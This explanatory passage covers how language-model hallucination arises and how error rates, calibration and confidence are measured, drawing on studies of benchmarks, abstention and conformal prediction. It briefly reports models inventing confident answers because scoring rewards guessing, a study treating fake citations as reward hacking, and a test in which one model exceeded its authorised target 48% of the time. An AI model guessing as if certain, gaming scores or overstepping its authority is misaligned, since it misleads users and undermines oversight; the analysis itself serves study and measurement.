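
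### What reasoning and search can fix

Some errors that look like ignorance come from how a model represents text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and here the chunks are D, EEP, SEE and K, so individual letters are hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly found one D. Reasoning can remove errors like this, but it cannot produce a person's birthday if the training data doesn't include it.

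A web search can supply a fact the model lacks if somebody has published it. Several studies have found that models make fewer false statements when they can retrieve documents. But a search may find sources that disagree, or it may find nothing useful, in which case the model must still either guess or abstain.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested these situations on three older OpenAI models. Given ten questions with documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, GPT-4o-mini answered three anyway. Given ten questions with two contradictory sources, it gave a definite answer every time. Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient eliminated both errors, but it then also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered from the documents. Across all 50 questions, the instruction reduced unsupported answers from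 38% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o, and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Abstaining was the right response to 40 of the 50 questions, so the test favoured caution much more than ordinary use would.

Retrieval and reasoning also do little to correct falsehoods that a model learned from its training data. If most of the training text on a subject repeats a misconception, the model may repeat it with high confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as repeating common conspiracy theories.

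### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to reply "I don't know" whenever it lacks an answer. But when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, all three answered incorrectly instead of saying they didn't know. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

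The paper's explanation is that developers choose models and training methods by their scores on standard tests (benchmarks). Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday scores slightly better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that an unhelpful "I don't know" could score lower than an answer containing some false statements.

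Penalising wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the probability of being right is *c*, the average score from answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying the expected score from answering by (1 − *t*) gives *c*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *c*)*t*, or *c* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident.

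| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, *t* = 0.5 | Average score, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The cutoff for flagging a mammogram followed from the same reasoning. Researchers have long used penalties for wrong answers, and so have some human exams, including entrance exams for Indian universities. The new proposal is to state the penalty in each question of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more specialised hallucination tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

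### Not knowing and guessing

Comparing two small OpenAI models shows how different not knowing an answer is from guessing one. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone. If each wrong answer were penalized 1 point, it would score −56 per 100 questions, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the team told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty and asked for their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the two could answer about the same number of questions, and neither could answer most of them. In the ordinary test, though, o4-mini gave false answers to more than three quarters of the questions, compared with about a fifth for GPT-5-mini.

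Every language model will inevitably lack some facts, but it can avoid presenting its guesses as facts. A user who is given an invented date may not realise that they need to look elsewhere, as they would if the model had answered "I don't know".

The journal version also tests whether ordinary scoring discourages developers from reducing false answers. In February 2026, the team put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models. They then applied a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results without any stated penalty. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

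| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard greatly reduced wrong answers for most of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Stating a 1-point penalty without the safeguard also raised the models' scores under that penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22 per question. But the models were still badly overconfident without the safeguard. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

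These results show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models is due to benchmarks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes without separating them empirically. The 2026 study is designed to compare questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally likely to lack the information in both cases, but the honest response differs.

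Like benchmarks, training on human preferences gives models an incentive to guess. Developers often train models on the preferences of human raters, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the leaderboards would not remove that incentive.

### Why models answer when they lack the information

A model can abstain selectively only if something inside it distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a signal in ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They used three sets of 1,000 questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents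 that lacked the necessary information.

Before a model produces the first token of a response, it computes a score for every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of this difference matched what the model then did about 98% of the time.

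The difference was larger for the answerable question in about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, averaged across the models and question sets. The models therefore contained useful information about whether they could answer. But the difference was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

The team traced the decision to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and components in later layers pushed towards abstaining. On many unanswerable questions the later push was too weak to reverse the earlier one. A small additional program that read these components' activity made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did and wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often.

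Some of these models' false answers were therefore failures to use information already available to them. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, although the improvement also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The question sets also differ from the birthday problem. It is probably easier for a model to detect that a passage doesn't contain an answer than to detect that its training data didn't contain a particular date.

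### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers argue that language models can't avoid stating some falsehoods. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues treat a model and the truth as computable functions that assign an answer to every question. They prove that no model can match the truth on all possible questions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire about how reliable a model seems to its users, concludes that if this proof is correct, hallucinations can't be eliminated and the practical aim should be to manage and disclose them.

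Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it could not replace a chatbot. They accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Kalai and Vempala likewise write that their bound does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated.

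The two sides mostly address different questions. Xu's result concerns a system that must answer every question correctly, whereas the database program can decline to answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system could avoid all hallucinations by abstaining on every input, and argues that the main issue is how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. A claim that a model "cannot hallucinate" therefore tells buyers little unless they also know what share of questions the model declines.

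In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a different objection, arguing that no change in incentives can remove hallucination because it comes from the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In their view, a transformer has to continue the text it is given and cannot withhold an answer. Its probabilities reflect how often words occur together, so a low probability does not mean the model has recognised that a fact is missing. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. In their experiments, this program blocked every false answer.

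GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that transformers cannot withhold answers. "I don't know" is a continuation of the text, and training can make it more likely. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this but regard abstention as one more learned pattern. In their view, the model has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues found signals that are evidence against that view, but the signals are unreliable, which supports the case for external checks. These checks are limited too, because a program can only confirm claims that its store of facts covers. The problem is not specific to transformers, since Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to calibrated language models of any architecture.

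Even ideal abstention would leave some errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 95% confidence in each of 1,000 answers. All of them pass a 90% threshold, and about 50 are wrong. Raising the threshold to 99% would remove those errors, but also the 950 or so correct answers. The model could instead give all 1,000 answers and state its confidence in each, so users would know to expect about one error in twenty.

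## How is an error rate measured, and how far can a published rate be trusted?

Checking some of a system's answers is the only way to find out whether its stated confidence is justified. Testers collect cases whose answers they know, run the system on them and count its mistakes. The resulting error rate describes those cases, and how well it describes later ones depends on how many cases the testers used, where the cases came from, how they marked the answers, and which total they divided the mistakes by.

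### Sampling error

If a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, its measured error rate is 5%, but another 1,000 cases would probably produce a few more or fewer mistakes. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If testers drew many such samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

One standard way to calculate an interval is the Wilson score method, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a paper on testing how well language models reason, uses for its results. If there are *k* mistakes in *n* cases and *p* = *k*/*n*, the interval is

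(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, this gives a range of 3.8% to 6.5%. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases: 200 mistakes in 4,000 give 4.4% to 5.7%.

A system that makes no mistakes on a test can still have an error rate above zero. If its true error rate is 1%, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 cases in a row right. A perfect score on 300 cases therefore makes rates well above 1% unlikely, but it does not rule out a rate of about 1%. When there are no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

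The same reasoning applies to the 0% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. That is clearly a large improvement, but how high the true rate could still be depends on the number of trials. With 50 trials it could be as high as about 6%, and with 3,000 about 0.1%.

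Research papers on AI now often publish intervals, though not always prominently. *SpeechDx* (2026), which tests AI that analyses patients' speech, gives them in every results table and includes a checklist with an item on reporting error bars and explaining how they were calculated. Training its 12 models many times would have cost too much, so the team used a method called the bootstrap. It repeatedly draws random samples from the test results, allowing the same case to appear more than once, and records how much the score varies. This accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but not in training. *CogniLoad* also gives intervals, but in an appendix because they would have cluttered the main chart.

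Companies tend to announce bare percentages, sometimes the best of several. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the scores were "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model reasons. Choosing the maximum exaggerates performance even if the setting makes no difference. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly at each of five settings. On a test of 100 questions, the best of its five scores would average between 84% and 85%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI's technical documentation did not always properly explain how the company had run its tests.

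### The denominator

The benefits software wrongly flagged 5% of honest claims, but those false flags made up 84% of all its flags. Published figures for language models can be as easy to misread. For example, the "hallucination rate" published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, is not the share of a model's answers that are false.

The rate comes from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed to measure both what models know and whether they recognise what they don't. It consists of hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models cannot search the web, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. Another language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, which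 is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct, and an answer of 28 is incorrect. The formula is

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

This error rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It excludes correct answers, so a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still make few mistakes. Among leading models in autumn 2026, the rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

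Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon, a more capable relative of Argon, answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gave wrong answers to 42% × 11%, or about 4.6%, of all questions.

The table makes the same conversion for other models. Some of the figures are calculated from the test's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so the model was wrong on about 12% of questions. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

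| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Fable's hallucination rate is slightly higher than Opus's, yet Fable made fewer mistakes because it answered more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Fable in accuracy, so its accuracy must be between Opus's 65% and Fable's 79%. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it was therefore wrong on between 12% and 21% of all questions.

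Someone who already has an answer needs the last column, because they know the model did not abstain. Someone choosing a model also needs to know how much harm a wrong answer would do. The net score deducts one point for each mistake, which puts Fable ahead of Carbon by 67 to 54. With the 9-point penalty from the discussion of guessing, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −30.

Sampling error matters little for comparisons this large. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current test has 3,000 questions, so a model that gets half right has a confidence interval of about 48% to 52%. The firm tests each model only once. Jackson and colleagues defend this by reporting that scores hardly changed when they ran a sample of models ten times. Those repeats show that scores are stable on the same questions, but a different set of questions could produce a different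 score.

### Getting the same task right every time

Most tests record how often a model succeeds on a single try, but people who automate a task need the model to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference with 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related variants. In one question, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

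The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related variants, they averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when an occasional success was enough, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably. The paper's main chart shows 12 of the models, with 95% confidence intervals. The least consistent of these scored 18.6% on the consistency measure, although it too could solve nearly every group of questions some of the time.

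A single-try score doesn't show whether a model fails occasionally on any question or always on the same ones. Suppose one model has a 97% chance of success on every try at every question, and another always succeeds on 97% of the questions and always fails on the rest. Both score 97% on a single try. If they have to answer each question correctly four times in a row, the first succeeds on 89% of the questions, and if they have to do so 20 times, it succeeds on 54%. The second stays at 97% in both cases. It is also easier to use safely, since a user can learn which tasks it fails and do those some other way.

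For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the error rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. The results therefore better support the claim that consistency can lag behind single-try accuracy than any estimate of how often models fail at everyday work.

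### Differences between the test and ordinary use

A test result can be precise and still be a poor guide to performance in use. One reason is distribution shift, which can raise the error rate even when every case is of a familiar type. Suppose a program misreads 2% of typed forms and 20% of handwritten ones. If 10% of the forms in the test are handwritten, its overall error rate is 3.8%. In an office where half of the forms are handwritten, the same program would misread 11%. The office could have predicted this if the vendor had published both rates, but not from the 3.8% alone.

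Cases of an unfamiliar type are a bigger problem. *FTC Order Requires Workado to Back Up Artificial Intelligence Detection Claims* (2025) describes a detector of AI-written text that Workado advertised as 98% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), independent testing found that it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, although Workado had told customers that it was trained on a much wider range of material, including blog posts. Under the settlement, Workado may not make claims about the detector's accuracy without reliable evidence. Because a detector's accuracy can differ greatly between types of text, an accuracy figure means little without a description of the texts used to measure it.

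Users may also run a model with different settings from the testers'. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The maximum setting costs ten times as much per task, which gives many users a reason not to choose it. But higher effort does not improve every measure. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

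Some apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong and a model's true error rate is 1%. The testers will count nearly all the faulty questions against the model, so its measured error rate will be about 4%, and about three quarters of the recorded errors will come from the answer key. For a model with a true error rate of 20%, the same key would raise the measured rate only to about 22%. Answer keys therefore need to be more accurate as models improve.

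Ambiguous questions cause similar trouble. One of the questions Jackson and colleagues drafted for AA-Omniscience was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have, and a model that named one other than the expected answer would have been marked wrong. Their question-writing program changed the question to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised the test again, correcting or clarifying faulty questions, removing those that had become too easy or were already public, and adding new ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Changing the questions can therefore affect one model's rate much more than another's, so rates from different versions of a test are not comparable.

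Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce the official answers without being able to solve similar questions. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked, and the model gets all of them right, along with 60% of the other 800. Its score is 68%, but a user with new questions should expect 60%. Testers can limit this problem by keeping their questions private, as Artificial Analysis does with most of its own.

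### Error rates by group

An overall rate can hide much higher rates for some groups, such as benefit claimants with irregular incomes. The British government found disparities between groups in its model for detecting benefit fraud. A language model's performance also varies by subject. In the original AA-Omniscience results, models from three companies led in the six broad fields, so the model with the best overall score was not the best choice for every user.

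Measuring error rates by group requires more data than measuring one overall rate. Two mistakes in 40 cases and 50 in 1,000 both give a 5% error rate, but with only 40 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. A test large enough for the whole population can therefore be too small to show whether a minority's error rate is three times the average.

Even with perfect measurements, there is a mathematical limit on how equal the rates can be. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Her identity is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for the share of flags that are right. If *b* is the base rate and *v* is the share of flags that are right, then

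false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate).

The formula follows from counting. The number of correct flags is the number of people who have the feature times (1 − false negative rate). The number of false flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − *v*)/*v*. The false positive rate is the number of false flags divided by the number of people without the feature.

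Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the software's flags are right and it misses 30% of the people it should flag. Each group has 3,000 members, but the base rate is 20% in one and 40% in the other.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the feature | 600 | 1,200 |
| Correct flags | 420 | 840 |
| False flags | 280 | 560 |
| People without the feature | 2,400 | 1,800 |
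| False positive rate | 12% | 31% |

An innocent person in the second group is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged. The second group has twice as many correct flags, so it must also have twice as many false ones for 60% of flags to be correct in both groups. Those false flags are also spread among fewer innocent people.

Developers could equalise the false positive rates instead, but then another measure would have to differ between the groups. If the software still missed 30% of the people it should flag in each group, and its false positive rate was 12% in both, 60% of flags would be right in the first group and 80% in the second. A caseworker would then have to treat identical flags differently depending on the claimant's group.

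Chouldechova applied the identity to COMPAS, software that gives US defendants a risk score. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If flags were equally reliable for both groups and the false negative rates were equal, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The recorded base rates may be unfair, because police may watch some groups more closely and so discover more of their offences. But the identity holds for whatever base rates the developers use.

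The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the software makes no errors. Otherwise, someone has to decide which rates should be equal, and users and decision subjects may want different answers. A caseworker mainly needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, while an honest claimant cares more about the chance of being falsely flagged. A vendor could truthfully tell the caseworker that 60% of flags are correct in both groups without mentioning that honest people in one group face a much higher risk of a false flag. An error profile, which lists false positive and false negative rates overall and by group, would show that difference.

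## Can a system tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong?

An error profile gives one error rate for a whole group, but some cases in the group are much harder than others. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer. To be useful, these scores should match how often the answers are right, and they should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

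### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Rudner and Toner give the example of a program that checks retinal scans for disease. If the program is calibrated, eight in ten patients to whom it assigns an 80% chance of disease have the disease. A doctor can then treat a patient with a 30% chance differently from one with a 0.1% chance, even though both are probably healthy.

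The table shows two imaginary models that each answer 1,000 questions and state the same confidence figures.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 (95%) | 340 (85%) |
| 80% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 195 (65%) |
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| 50% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 25 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 790 (79%) | 640 (64%) |

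This kind of overconfidence is easy to correct. A developer with these results could display 85% whenever the model states 95%, 65% whenever it states 80%, and so on. The displayed figures would then be calibrated, as long as new questions resembled the old ones.

Calibration alone is not enough to identify which answers are likely to be wrong. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help people decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that is right 79% of the time and states 79% confidence in every answer gives users no idea which answers to check. Replacing 79% with another number cannot fix this, because right and wrong answers would still have the same number.

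A classifier's scores are often not calibrated. Rudner and Toner explain that developers train classifiers mainly to be accurate, so an answer with a score of 99.9% is not necessarily more likely to be right than one with a score of 95%. The scores must also add up to 100% across the available answers, so a program that reads handwritten postcodes has to divide 100% among the ten digits even when the image shows a squashed insect.

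### Answering only the most confident cases

In selective prediction, a system ranks its answers by confidence, gives those at the top and abstains on the rest. The next table compares selective prediction by the calibrated model with that of the model that always reports 79% confidence, whose selection can only be random, and with an ideal ranking that puts every right answer above every wrong one.

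| Share answered | Error rate, calibrated model | Error rate, always 79% | Error rate, ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 21% | 0% |
| 70% | 11% | 21% | 0% |
| 90% | 18% | 21% | 12% |
| 100% | 21% | 21% | 21% |

A risk–coverage curve plots these figures, with the share of questions answered along the bottom and the error rate up the side. The lower the curve, the better the system separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The share of questions a system should answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as with the penalties for guessing.

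Selective prediction also works for the overconfident model, because its confidence scores are too high but still put its answers in the right order. If it answers only the 40% of questions with the highest scores, its error rate falls from 36% to 15%. Ranking cannot remove the errors within a top group, however, so getting the calibrated model's error rate below 5% would take some other signal.

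### Conformal prediction

A system can also give a list of possible answers that is very likely to include the right one. Conformal prediction is a way to make such lists with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a program identifies mushrooms from photographs by giving each species a probability, and its developers want the right species to be on the list at least 90% of the time. They can do the following:

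1. Take 99 photographs that the program did not learn from and whose species they know.
2. Give each photograph a score of 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct species. A high score means the program did badly.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new photograph, score every species in the same way and list all those at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the program lists every species with a probability of at least 15%. When a clear photograph has a 97% probability of showing a field mushroom, the program lists only that species. If the photograph is blurred and the probabilities are 55% for a field mushroom, 25% for a yellow stainer (a poisonous lookalike) and less than 15% for each other species, it lists both the field mushroom and the yellow stainer.

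The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. The new photograph's score for its correct species and the 99 earlier scores make 100 scores in total. If all the photographs come from the same source, in no particular order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The correct species is on the list if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance of happening. In general, with *n* held-out cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cutoff is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. The chance of including the right answer is then at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is never less than 1 − α.

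This works for any program, because a bad one produces longer lists. But the 90% is an average over possible sets of held-out photographs as well as new ones, so the true figure for a particular set of 99 may be a few percentage points higher or lower. The guarantee also fails if the new photographs come from a different source, and Rudner and Toner warn that this is often impossible to detect.

### Why there is no useful guarantee for each case

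A guarantee that holds on average can hide very poor results for some people. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, and 95% of the ranges are right. If 4% of the patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall, as long as they were right for 99% of the others.

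Patients would presumably prefer a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone of their own age, history and symptoms. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. The problem arises when inputs vary continuously, as precise blood pressure readings do, so no earlier patient matches the new one exactly. The drug might have a completely different effect on people with exactly this patient's measurements, and the records can't rule that out. A range that allows for every such possibility must be infinitely wide on average.

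Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% accuracy for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. An easy but wasteful way to provide this is to make the ranges right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if all the errors fell in one group of that size, only 5% of its members would get a wrong range. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this without assumptions about the data. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the ranges have to be about 43% wider than ordinary 95% ranges, or about 78% wider to protect every group of at least 1%.

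It is therefore easier to guarantee how often a system will be wrong than to guarantee in which cases. A guarantee about the overall error rate needs only a representative sample of cases. A guarantee about each case also needs an assumption about how cases are related, for example that patients with similar measurements respond similarly. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several methods that relax the requirement, including one by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

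Developers can still give guarantees for groups they define in advance, such as men under 25, by running the algorithm separately for each group. Each group then needs its own held-out cases. If a group has fewer than 19 of them, the algorithm can give a 95% guarantee only by including every possible answer.

A system's confidence may still be a very useful guide to individual cases, even though these results rule out any guarantee that it will be.

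### Asking a language model how confident it is

The simplest method for a language model is to ask it to state its confidence along with its answer. This method can be used even with commercial models whose internal probabilities are not available to users. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 15 models, since superseded, using 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations or puzzles about moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

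They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model gets the best average score by stating the true probability that it is right, so exaggeration does not pay.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak basis for comparing people with models. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

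ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy and on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The calibrated model in the first table would score 0.14, and the one that always states 79% would score 0.166, although both are perfectly calibrated. A calibrated model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% would score 0.24. Scoring worse than random guessing is therefore not proof of poor calibration. But no calibrated model can be expected to score above 0.25, so the 0.367 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does show serious miscalibration. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident about the puzzles and the words from books.

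Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at low. Much smaller models can be almost useless at this task. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities these models assign to possible next tokens are a considerably better guide to which answers are right.

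### Comparing repeated answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, a sign that it was guessing. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, generates several responses and measures how much they contradict each other. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the idea behind this method as an intuition that responses based on knowledge are more consistent.

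Simply comparing the words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues applied to detecting hallucinations in 2024, compares meanings. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, sets out the steps. The detector collects several answers, and a second model judges which of them imply each other. Two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other, so "March 1932" and "1932" would be separate. The detector then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates

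semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is a group's share of the total probability and Σ means the sum over all groups.

Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge's opening date ten times, and all the answers have equal weight. If seven mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1936, the entropy is 1.16 bits. It would be 3.32 bits if all ten had different meanings, and zero if they all meant the same thing. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

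The main drawback is that the system must generate extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a statistical method for estimating semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

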